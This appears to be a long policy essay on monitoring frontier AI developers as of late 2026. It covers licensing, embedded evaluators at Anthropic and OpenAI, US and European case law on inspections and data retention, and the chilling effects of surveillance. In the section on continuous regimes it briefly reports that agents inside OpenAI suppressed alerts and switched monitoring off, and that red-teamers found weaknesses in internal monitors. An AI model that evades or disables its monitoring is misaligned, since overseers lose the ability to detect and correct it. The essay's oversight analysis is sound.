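Dean Ball thinks the order created a licensing system anyway. He worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, helped write its AI strategy and now works at OpenAI. In June, he argued in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that two events had proved him right. The administration had withdrawn public access to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's newest model, because of security fears, and OpenAI then appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request.

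Ball's main complaint is that nobody knew how to get a licence. The government had published no standard, and he believed that officials did not know what would satisfy them. An official without a standard has little reason to approve a model and risk being blamed if something goes wrong, so Ball expected officials to refuse every time. He also thought few of the decision-makers understood frontier AI. The testing centre's staff did, but they had reportedly been under orders not to work for much of the crisis.

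Ball does not oppose intervention in principle. He says the administration's worries about catastrophic risk are legitimate and criticises officials who had mocked such worries. But he thinks safety improves when many people use a model and the developer fixes what goes wrong. He also thinks limiting the best models to a few powerful organisations, including the government, would itself be dangerous.

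Ball's argument is fairly convincing as an account of June 2026. A company that depends on the government's goodwill may not feel free to refuse a request, even if the order says participation is voluntary. Ball has an obvious interest, since OpenAI's model was one of the two affected, and two cases in a month are not enough to show that a permanent system exists. Still, they show that officials could restrict a frontier model without any law requiring their approval.

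But none of this was monitoring. The administration could stop the public from using Fable 5, but nothing in the June order let officials watch Anthropic train the next model or see how the company's staff used it. The Hugging Face attack began about five weeks after Trump signed the order, which gave the government no way to notice it.

### The testing centre loses its independence

The centre's director left in April, within days of starting, after the White House asked him to resign. His successor, Chris Fall, had left by late July. The centre now has its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

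In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported a plan to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. The stated reason was to bring the centre's leaders closer to decisions on AI. On 8 November, the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* cited two former officials who said the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that politicians could alter or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. Others think the arrangement might bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, but with publication stopped, outsiders would struggle to tell whether anyone had altered a finding.

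The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. On that budget, it could hardly station many inspectors in AI companies even if Congress gave it the power.

### The accord and the task force

After the summer's incidents, Trump turned to the companies, and on 29 September 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal and external reviews of their work. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes Trump praising the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The Associated Press found in November that his administration had not said how it would check whether the companies were keeping their promises.

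On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reports that the task force will review how federal agencies learn about AI break-ins and other failures, and will recommend what role the government should play in oversight. It has 120 days, so its report should arrive around the start of February 2027. The review is sensible, given how long news of the Medicare breach took to reach the Australian government. But Clayton has argued against pausing AI development, according to WBOI's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026), and Trump has told the force to keep America ahead, so the report seems unlikely to recommend resident inspectors.

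Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed a less demanding approach. Its October framework would require companies to tell the government how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). This would cover a gap in compute monitoring, because an inspector counting chips can't see whether people or AI agents are designing the next model.

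Some of this information is already public. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 has a section on the risks of automating its research, and METR published an external review of that section on 5 November. A legal duty would require similar disclosure from companies that prefer not to publish this information. But officials would still be relying on each company's own account unless they could also inspect its records.

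### Embedded evaluators

The closest equivalent to a resident inspector at an AI company is an evaluator from a private organisation. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give outside evaluators desks, badges and access to its training and safety procedures. They would be able to publish their main findings without editorial control, according to Ough (2026), in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*. Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly endorsed the idea and promised "employee-like access".

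Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was the consultancy Accenture, which it would pay directly. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. The choice was awkward because Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had published an open letter saying that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

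On 15 October Anthropic announced a stronger arrangement with the non-profit METR. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access, with METR at the highest. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, is at the lowest and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, so Anthropic seems to have conceded some of that control.

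In October, OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders. If so, that is a serious problem for any evaluator, regardless of the company's policy.

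On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models secretly work against their developers and whether the company would notice. Apollo's terms are much more restrictive than METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages its staff to share information | Pre-approved employees; OpenAI must be involved before substantive talks with others |
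| Limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Only agreed models, periods and questions; no internal Slack messages |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions | Own conclusions, but OpenAI can withhold supporting evidence |
| Disputed redactions | METR can object in public | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

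Apollo has some protections. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data just because it is unfavourable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). But Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

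Of the other three, METR will look for dangerous behaviour that OpenAI's tests may have missed and examine whether OpenAI's monitoring can recognise such behaviour. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce will assess the tests OpenAI runs after training. In 2027, it plans to study how OpenAI uses those tests to decide on a release.

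Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the internal messaging system. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but says the programme does not meet Altman's September commitment. That seems right, because an employee who could speak only to colleagues on a list and could not read company messages would not have anything like normal access. Anthropic has come much closer to its pledge, though so far with only one evaluator.

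Anthropic compares METR's role to that of examiners in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against Anthropic. He argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six METR researchers can't audit a frontier developer and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents.

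By headcount, the comparison is more favorable to Anthropic than Krell suggests. JPMorgan had about 260,000 employees in 2012, or 4,000 for every OCC examiner on site. Scher and colleagues estimate that all the leading AI companies had about 5,000 technical staff in 2025, so METR has far more evaluators per employee. But AI agents now produce much of the material an evaluator would need to read. Krell is right about its volume, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack found.

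Legal authority is a more important difference. JPMorgan could not choose its examiners, tell them what to study or dismiss them, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators and, as the Associated Press points out, can limit their access or stop using them.

### Which regimes are continuous?

Resident inspectors continuously monitor nuclear plants and large banks, and the companies can't refuse them. None of the AI regimes monitors developers continuously. The state laws and the Chinese filing system mostly collect documents, as Biden's order did. The EU also lets the Commission inspect a model when it has a reason to. American officials test finished or nearly finished models with the developers' agreement. METR's role at Anthropic is the closest to continuous monitoring, but METR is not a government body.

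AI companies monitor their own agents with automated systems, but these are not very reliable yet. METR and Redwood Research each lent an employee to a three-week attempt to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring, and METR reported in October that they had found several new weaknesses. According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI reported the same month that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch monitoring off. A government inspector at OpenAI would probably have to rely on the same system, unless the government built its own.

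## Would continuous monitoring be lawful?

Resident inspectors at nuclear plants and banks work under statutes that Congress wrote for those industries. Congress has written none for AI companies, so American judges would rely on older cases about junkyards, hotels, pesticides and telephone records. Those cases and their European counterparts suggest that universal monitoring would be unlawful in both the United States and Europe. A scheme confined to a few companies could probably be lawful if a legislature designed it carefully.

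To test the rules, suppose a government official has a permanent login to an AI company's code repository and can read anything in it at any hour without asking.

### The encryption cases

In the early 1990s the American government classed encryption software as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department told him he needed an export licence. Under later rules, posting such code on the internet counted as exporting it.

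Bernstein won by two judges to one in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations, and that programmers write it partly for other people to read. When the government objected that code also makes computers do things, the majority answered that a text can have a practical function and still be speech. It struck down the licensing scheme because the scheme gave officials unlimited discretion, set no final deadline and provided no review by a judge.

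Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. Officials let him export a printed textbook chapter containing such code but said an electronic copy would need a licence. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, and sent the case back to a lower court because the government had just changed its rules.

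These cases protect code from regulation less firmly than people who cite them often suggest. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the Bernstein opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, as the IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice* records. The government then relaxed its rules, and the rehearing never produced a ruling. Even the withdrawn opinion said that much software is surely not expressive. Junger still stands, but the Sixth Circuit said that national security can outweigh the right to share code, and did not decide whether it did in that case. In Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001), another appeals court agreed that code is speech but still upheld an order forbidding a hacker magazine to publish a program that unlocked DVDs.

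Model weights have a weaker claim to First Amendment protection than source code does. Bernstein won because people read source code, but people don't read the trillion numbers in a model. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued in Lawfare in 2024 that the First Amendment gives no general right to distribute weights. One reply is that researchers publish weights so that other researchers can study them, much as Bernstein was doing with Snuffle.

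More importantly, these cases were about publishing, and the official with the login stops nobody from writing or publishing anything. In Laird v. Tatum (1972), the Supreme Court held that political activists could not sue merely because the existence of Army surveillance discouraged them from speaking. A programmer who felt inhibited by the official might lose for the same reason.

The official's position would be much weaker if nobody could publish code without his approval. That would be a licensing scheme for speech, and under Freedman v. Maryland, a 1965 film censorship case, the government would have to decide quickly, allow prompt review by a judge and carry the burden of justifying a refusal. Requiring approval for a training run, as Scher and colleagues' draft agreement does, is probably easier to defend, since a training run looks more like an industrial process than a publication.

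Universal monitoring would also invite an objection that succeeded in Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta (2021). California had required tens of thousands of charities to tell the state, in confidence, who their main donors were. The Supreme Court struck the rule down, partly because the state hardly ever used the lists to start an investigation. Many open-source projects are voluntary associations too, a few of them with political aims, and the government would be collecting everyone's code in case some of it proved useful.

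### Reporting duties

A law that makes a company report something compels it to speak. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that American courts use for such laws:

- Strict scrutiny requires a compelling state interest and a narrowly tailored law. Laws rarely survive it.
- The Central Hudson test, for commercial speech, requires a substantial interest that the law directly advances without going further than necessary.
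- The Zauderer test, also for commercial speech, requires only that the disclosure be factual, uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. Most laws survive it.

The outcome therefore depends heavily on which test a court picks, and that has become harder to predict. In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply Zauderer to notices about abortion because the subject was controversial. Companies have since argued, sometimes successfully, that many other subjects are controversial. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a California law that made online services report on the risks their products posed to children, because the law required them to give opinions about harmful content.

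The main AI case so far is a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI to block AB 2013, a California law that makes developers publish a summary of their training data. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He thought the summaries probably counted as commercial speech because they help customers compare models, and he applied the Central Hudson test. But he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. Atkins (2026) reports in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* that the appeal judges seemed sceptical of xAI at a hearing on 18 November and cited their court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change.

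The drug-price case matters more for monitoring than the xAI case because it involves reports to a state agency. Oregon makes drug manufacturers report information about their costs, revenues and prices, most of which the agency publishes. The Ninth Circuit upheld the law in *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025). *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, a commentary on the ruling, takes it to mean that within the Ninth Circuit a reporting duty faces strict scrutiny only if it requires a political or ideological statement. PhRMA (2026), the manufacturers' association, has asked the Supreme Court to overturn the ruling, complaining that the judges let Oregon justify the law merely as a way to correct "information asymmetries". If that reason is enough for drug prices, it is surely enough for AI, where the asymmetry is far greater.

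A duty to report the number of chips, the size of a training run or the date of an incident looks fairly safe from legal challenge. A duty to assess whether a model might cause a catastrophe is more exposed, since a company could argue that the state is forcing it to give an opinion on a disputed question. Models that never go on sale raise another unresolved problem, because Bernal's reasoning relied on customers comparing products, and the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was never going to have customers. A court might still allow the report under the Oregon ruling, but PhRMA itself reads that ruling as covering "product-specific" information, and an internal research model may not be a product.

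Legislators can reduce these risks by requiring less information. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes a register of frontier models. Developers would tell only the government about each model's size, training data, tests and known risks, and would not have to meet any safety standard. Confidential reports would harm companies less than public ones, but the California charities case shows that courts can strike down a poorly targeted law even when reports are confidential. Litigation can also lead to changes in a law before any court rules on it. xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act in April 2026 (IAPP, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026), and the state has since replaced the act with a narrower one (National Law Review, *U.S. AI Law*, 2026).

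### Does the official need a warrant?

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and it protects businesses as well as homes. In 1975 a federal safety inspector asked to inspect an electrical and plumbing firm in Idaho. The owner, Bill Barlow, learned that nobody had complained about him and sent the inspector away. In Marshall v. Barlow's (1978), the Supreme Court held that an inspector generally needs a warrant if the owner refuses. But this kind of warrant is easy to get, because the inspector doesn't need evidence of a crime and can instead show that the business was chosen under a neutral inspection plan.

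Under this rule, the official with the login would need a warrant as soon as the company objected. A judge could readily approve a visit under a plan to inspect every frontier developer four times a year. A permanent login would be harder to approve, because a warrant normally authorises a particular search, while the login would allow any search the official later chose to make.

Closely regulated industries, whose owners can expect inspectors, are an exception to the warrant requirement. In New York v. Burger (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a warrantless police inspection of a Brooklyn junkyard that had turned up stolen car parts, and it set three conditions for such schemes. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, warrantless inspections must be necessary to the scheme, and the statute must substitute for a warrant by telling owners what to expect and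 limiting the inspectors' discretion over time, place and scope.

A well-written AI statute could meet these conditions. Preventing catastrophic attacks is a substantial interest, and a developer with advance notice could delete or alter logs. But the login in the example would fail the third condition because it has no limits. Congress could fix this by allowing the official to open only training code and agent logs, only for stated purposes, and by requiring a record of everything he opens.

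Whether AI counts as closely regulated is much less certain. In City of Los Angeles v. Patel (2015), the Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to any police officer who asked. It said it had recognised only four closely regulated industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and running a junkyard. It refused to add hotels because nothing about running one poses a clear and significant risk to the public. Lower courts have added other industries, such as trucking.

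A lawyer for the AI companies would argue that the industry is far from closely regulated, because its main federal obligations are voluntary. A government lawyer would cite Donovan v. Dewey (1981), in which the Court upheld regular warrantless inspections of mines. The Court observed that if only a long history of regulation counted, a new industry such as nuclear power could never qualify as closely regulated. The government lawyer would have the better argument if Congress passed a detailed statute first, but hardly any argument if officials started inspecting under a general power.

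Under Patel, the government also doesn't usually need to prove that the industry is special if a company can object to a judge or an administrative tribunal before complying. The hotel rule failed because an owner who refused could go to jail before any neutral person had considered the demand. The Court suggested that police could guard a register to prevent tampering while the owner objected. The equivalent for AI would be to require companies to keep logs that nobody can alter and let officials demand specific parts of them. Officials would get records somewhat more slowly, but they would not need a permanent login.

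Universal monitoring would fail under all of these cases. The people who write software do not all belong to a closely regulated industry, and many of them work at home, where Fourth Amendment protection is strongest. In United States v. Jones (2012), the Court held that attaching a tracking device to a suspect's car was a search. Installing a monitoring program on 48 million people's computers would be harder to defend.

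### Code and records in the cloud

The government might bypass the developer and request the code from the firm that hosts it. Under cases from the 1970s, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they hand to a third party, such as a bank. Carpenter v. United States (2018) limited this rule. Police had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's location records from his phone company without a warrant. The Supreme Court held that they needed one, because the records gave such a complete picture of his life and he could hardly avoid creating them.

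The Court called its decision narrow, but the majority indicated that documents people store with a company remain their own papers and deserve full protection. A private repository fits that description well. So if GitHub gave the official his login instead of the AI company, he would probably still need a warrant to read the code.

A cloud provider's own records, such as how many chips each customer rents, are more like a bank's records of its accounts. Customers would struggle to object to a government demand for these records, but the provider could. In 2019 a federal judge blocked a New York City law that required Airbnb and similar companies to hand over data every month on all their listings in the city. But in 1974 the Supreme Court upheld rules that make banks report large cash transactions. A duty to report everyone with an account would resemble the New York law, while one limited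 to customers who rent more than, say, 10,000 chips would be closer to the bank rules.

### Trade secrets and inspectors' desks

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property, and in Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984) the Supreme Court held that this includes trade secrets. Monsanto had given a federal agency test data on its pesticides. The Court held that disclosing the data could be a taking if Monsanto had submitted them while the law promised secrecy. Disclosing data submitted later was not a taking, because Monsanto knew the agency could disclose them and accepted that condition in return for permission to sell the pesticides.

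On this reasoning, an official who reads an AI company's code and keeps it secret probably hasn't taken the company's property, but one who passes it to a competitor may well have. The government could then owe an enormous sum for a frontier developer's best methods. This is a serious problem for AI Frontiers' plan to let Chinese inspectors read American companies' code. But the remedy in Monsanto was money, so a takings claim would more likely make such a scheme expensive than stop it.

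The Supreme Court has since made it harder for governments to rely on the bargain in Monsanto. In Horne v. Department of Agriculture (2015), officials argued that raisin growers, by choosing to sell raisins, had accepted a scheme that required them to surrender part of their crop. Chief Justice Roberts replied that raisins are a healthy snack, not a dangerous pesticide, and that being allowed to sell them is not a special favour from the government. A court would have to decide whether a frontier model is more like raisins or a dangerous pesticide. The Ninth Circuit rejected a trade-secrets claim in the Oregon case, but the manufacturers have asked the Supreme Court to review that ruling too.

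Placing a resident inspector on a company's premises may also count as taking its property. In Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid (2021), the Court held that California took property by letting union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. It added that the government can normally require access for inspections as a condition of a licence or similar benefit, provided the access is related and proportionate to the risk. Congress would therefore face less legal risk if it made resident inspectors a condition of a licence, which is a difficulty for people who want monitoring without licensing.

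### Can a president do this alone?

Courts would probably not allow continuous monitoring for long. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court made him give them back because Congress had not authorised the seizure. In West Virginia v. EPA (2022), the Court required clear authority from Congress before an agency could claim a power of great economic and political importance. Biden's reporting order used a law that lets presidents collect information about the industrial base. That law at least arguably covered quarterly reports, but permanent access to companies' repositories would be much harder to justify under it.

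If a company consents to monitoring, most of the search problems disappear, but the company can generally withdraw its consent later. An international agreement would not solve the constitutional problems, since the Supreme Court held in Reid v. Covert (1957) that treaties can't override the Bill of Rights.

### Europe

In Europe, the Court of Justice in Luxembourg interprets EU law, and the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg applies a separate convention that also binds countries outside the EU, including Britain. Both courts ask whether an interference with privacy has a clear legal basis and a legitimate aim, whether it is necessary, and whether its benefit is proportionate to the intrusion. EU law also forbids destroying the essence of a right, however important the aim. Neither court has an equivalent of the American list of closely regulated industries.

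The Luxembourg court has for more than a decade applied this to a scheme rather like universal monitoring. A 2006 EU directive made telecoms companies keep records of everyone's calls and internet connections for six months to two years. The records showed who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. In Digital Rights Ireland (2014), the court struck down the directive because it covered practically the whole population, including people with no link to any crime. In Tele2 Sverige (2016), it held that member states also could not impose general retention to fight crime under their own laws.

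Governments complained, and the court later allowed some exceptions. Under La Quadrature du Net (2020), a state may order general retention for a limited period, subject to independent review, if it faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable. States may also retain data about particular groups or places. A 2024 ruling let them keep internet addresses to fight ordinary crime if they store the addresses separately from other data.

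A government might argue that catastrophic AI is a foreseeable threat of this kind, but the exception is temporary, and the danger that somebody will write a harmful program never ends. Universal monitoring would also collect the content of people's work. In Schrems (2015), the Luxembourg court held that giving authorities general access to the content of electronic communications violates the essence of the right to privacy, so it can't be justified as necessary. Code repositories aren't quite the same as email, but developers discuss their work in them, and the court would probably consider the two similar.

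The court also considered false positives in 2022, when it reviewed the EU's system for screening air passengers. It noted that at least five out of every six people flagged by the automated checks had been flagged wrongly. By comparison, the detector for dangerous programmers in the earlier example was wrong about 999 of every thousand people it flagged. The court let the passenger screening continue under strict limits, and ruled out self-learning AI that changes its own criteria without human involvement.

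The Strasbourg court is more tolerant of mass interception. In Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom (2021), it accepted that intelligence agencies may collect communications in bulk, but it found that Britain had broken the convention because no independent body authorised the collection at the start. The court was stricter about encryption in Podchasov v. Russia (2024), in which a Telegram user challenged an order requiring the messaging company to help the security service decrypt messages. It found a violation, partly because complying would have weakened the encryption for all users. A government that needed back doors to read developers' private code would face the same objection.

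The closest European case to giving an official a login is Zakharov v. Russia (2015). Russian law required phone companies to install equipment that gave the security service direct access to all calls, so its officers never had to show the companies a warrant. The European Court of Human Rights considered such a system especially open to abuse. It would presumably have the same concern about a login whose use nobody outside the government checks, even if it gave access to only one company's code.

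Monitoring only a few companies is more likely to be lawful. The convention protects business premises, but the Strasbourg court has said that states may interfere with them more freely than with homes. In Société Colas Est v. France (2002), it still found a violation after competition officials raided building firms and seized thousands of documents without a judge's approval. In 2015, however, the Luxembourg court accepted that the European Commission may inspect a company's offices without a judge's approval, because the company can challenge the inspection afterwards. The Commission's power to examine AI models on request is well within what that ruling allows. Employees also have a right to privacy at work, so an official would need a stronger reason to read staff messages than to read training code.

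Counting chips raises few of these problems, because the location of a chip in a commercial data centre reveals little about anyone. The Global Network Initiative's *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* still describes the tracking mechanisms under discussion in the United States as potentially intrusive, and they would be more so if they were extended to home computers.

### A right to compute

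Montana has legislated in the opposite direction with its Right to Compute Act, which the governor signed in April 2025. The act treats the private ownership and lawful use of computers as part of the fundamental rights to property and free expression. State and local governments may restrict them only when the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a test close to strict scrutiny. The act also requires a risk management policy for AI-controlled critical infrastructure, so its supporters evidently did not object to all regulation.

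The act would block much of what Barnett and his colleagues want if Montana tried to do it alone. Requiring owners to move every cluster above 16 H100s into a registered facility plainly restricts how people use their computers, though it is less clear that requiring them to report a cluster does. The act also binds only Montana's authorities. A valid federal law would override it, and the state's next legislature could repeal it, so for now it is more a sign of political resistance to monitoring than a serious legal obstacle.

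### The version most likely to survive

The legally safest design would start with a statute covering only companies above a high compute threshold. These companies would report facts about their chips, training runs and incidents to a body required to keep the information secret. Inspectors would visit according to a published plan, and a company could ask a judge to review any wider demand before complying. Little in this design would be unfamiliar to an American or European court, but the monitoring would be only partly continuous.

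Lawyers would disagree most about standing access. In the United States, its legality would probably depend on whether judges accept AI as a closely regulated industry. Limiting the access to the logs of AI agents would make it easier to defend. Someone would have needed to read these logs to catch the Hugging Face attack, and they are less private than employees' messages because they mostly record what software did. They still contain the instructions that staff gave the agents and sometimes customers' data, which an official would have to justify reading or find a way to exclude.

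## What would it cost in privacy and political freedom?

A lawful monitoring scheme could still do a lot of damage. Officials would learn things about people that have nothing to do with dangerous software. Some developers would give up lawful work because they thought somebody was watching, which is known as a chilling effect. A later government could use the system for other purposes, and spies or criminals could break into it. Better security would keep out the spies, but it wouldn't limit what officials with legal access could look at.

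### What code gives away

A code repository usually records the name and email address of whoever made each change, and the time. A few months of these records would show when a programmer works, sleeps and goes on holiday. They would perhaps also show that she never works between Friday evening and Saturday evening, which could suggest that she observes the Jewish Sabbath. The discussions attached to the code may be more personal, since colleagues use them to argue, complain and explain why they were away.

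Her employer would reveal its unreleased products and its list of unfixed security faults, which would be useful to any government that also hacks into computers. If she works as a contractor, her code may describe the internal systems of a hospital or law firm that never dealt with the monitoring agency. Private code often contains working passwords too. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding them, reported in 2025 that 35 per cent of the private repositories it scanned had at least one password or key in plain text.

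Removing programmers' names would protect their privacy only partly, because their coding style can identify them. In 2015 the computer scientist Aylin Caliskan and colleagues trained a program on code by 1,600 entrants to a programming contest, and it matched unsigned code to the right author 94 per cent of the time. Picking one author out of 48 million would be much harder. Personal style presumably also fades as AI writes more of the code, although programmers' requests to an AI assistant would still be in their own words.

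### Do people change their behaviour?

The best evidence comes from June 2013, when former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents about PRISM, a programme that collected data from American internet companies. The news was sudden, so researchers could compare what people read before and after it.

Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, counted monthly visits to 48 English Wikipedia articles between January 2012 and August 2014, about 81 million visits in all. The articles matched words that the Department of Homeland Security lists under "terrorism" when it monitors social media, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". Jon Penney, a legal scholar, fitted this equation to the totals:

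visits = a + bt + cD + ds

Here t is the number of months since the start of the data, D is 0 before the revelations and 1 after them, and s is the number of months since the revelations. The value of c gives the sudden change in June 2013, and d gives the change in the trend. He then repeated the analysis with other groups of articles:

| Articles | Sudden change in monthly visits | Percentage |
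|---|---|---|
| All 48 on terrorism | −995,085 | −34% |
| The same without "Hamas" | −693,617 | −24% |
| The 30 that raised most privacy concern | −225,867 | −26% |
| 25 on domestic security agencies and related topics | −24,638 | Not statistically significant |
| All of English Wikipedia | Not comparable | −15% |

The Hamas article distorts the first row. It had about 72,000 visits in an ordinary month, but 929,000 in November 2012 and 1.2 million in July 2014, when Israel and Hamas were at war in Gaza. Without it, the sudden fall is smaller, but the trend reverses, from growth of about 41,000 visits a month before June 2013 to a decline of about 26,000 a month afterward. Penney thought the reversal might mean a permanent chilling effect.

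The long decline may have little to do with the NSA. *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a mostly admiring review in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, The Signpost, notes that the article counts covered only desktop computers, and readers were moving to phones. Penney's figures for the whole of English Wikipedia, which included phones, showed visits still growing. But a gradual move to phones can't explain a sharp drop in one month.

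Another problem with the drop is that views across English Wikipedia fell by 15 per cent at the same time. Penney subtracts this and still finds a fall of about 10 percentage points for the terrorism articles. His equation has no term for the time of year, and many students presumably stop looking things up in June. But students also read about government agencies, and views of those articles hardly changed. This is weak evidence because his first model fitted those articles badly. He reports that the contrast with the terrorism articles was stronger in a second version, which left out two articles that had abnormal traffic in some months. Neither version had a true control group, because the news reached everyone at once.

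Penney also asked 415 internet users how likely they were to avoid these topics if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). He considered this noteworthy, but it is on the unlikely side of the midpoint.

An earlier study by Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker, which Penney partly copied, used Google's figures for 282 search terms in 11 countries. In a note published by Wittes in *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance* (2014), Tucker admitted that there were many reasons to expect no effect. The study found that searches for sensitive terms fell by about 5 per cent. Accounts differ on where this happened. According to the abstract, which The Living Library reproduces, people in several countries avoided terms that might get them into trouble with the American government, whereas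 StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) describes a small but definite change in the United States alone. Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* reports that searches returned to normal after a few months.

So some people probably did avoid sensitive topics for a while, and a fall of 5 or 10 per cent is a reasonable guess. Even a fall of that size could matter. Penney, quoted in The Intercept (2016), called it a real threat to democratic debate if people are scared away from learning about terrorism and national security. The people who stop reading may also be disproportionately those with most reason to fear the authorities.

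Unlike Wikipedia's readers, programmers under continuous monitoring would be making things rather than looking them up, and they would know about the monitoring from the start. The nearest comparison may be a 2013 survey by PEN America, a writers' organisation that campaigns for free expression. Of the more than 500 American writers who responded, 16 per cent said they had avoided writing or speaking about some topic because of surveillance. PEN America was surveying its own members, so the figure could well be too high.

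Developers would also have reason to worry about being flagged by mistake. If the detector in the earlier example flagged 0.1 per cent of innocent developers each year, and each year's result were independent, a programmer with a 40-year career would have about a 4 per cent chance of being flagged at least once (1 − 0.999⁴⁰). Someone who works on encryption, hacking tools for security tests, or software that helps dissidents avoid censorship would expect a much higher chance. The sensible response would be to work on something else, and nobody would count the programs that were not written as a result.

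Proponents want some self-censorship. Scher and colleagues hope that researchers will avoid forbidden subjects without anyone having to catch them. But because the line between forbidden and permitted work is so unclear, cautious people would also avoid permitted work that seemed close to it. Researchers who test models for dangerous abilities might be among the first to leave, since their work looks so much like what the monitors are trying to find.

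### Other uses for the same system

A provision called Section 702 lets American agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. Messages that Americans send to those foreigners also enter the database, which the FBI may search for foreign intelligence or evidence of crime. A court opinion that the government released in 2023 described searches for 133 people arrested around the time of the George Floyd protests and for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Justice Department reviewers found that only eight of the donor search terms had strong enough ties to foreign influence to justify the search.

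This example supports both sides. The FBI used a database meant for watching foreigners to look up protesters and political donors. But the reviewers could find the improper searches because the system kept records of them, and after the FBI tightened its procedures, its yearly searches for Americans fell from about three million to about 120,000. Oversight worked, although it came some time after the improper searches and in a country with independent courts.

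Surveillance powers can also be used for minor matters. In 2008 Poole council, in southern England, secretly followed a family for about three weeks to find out whether they lived in a school's catchment area. It used a law better known for its use against terrorism and serious crime. A tribunal later ruled the surveillance unlawful.

A system that searched everyone's code for dangerous AI would also find copyright infringement, sanctions evasion and encrypted messaging apps every day. Officials who ignored these findings would have to explain why after the first scandal. Monitoring could expand to such purposes without anyone planning it, because each new use would cost little once the system was built, and some would be popular.

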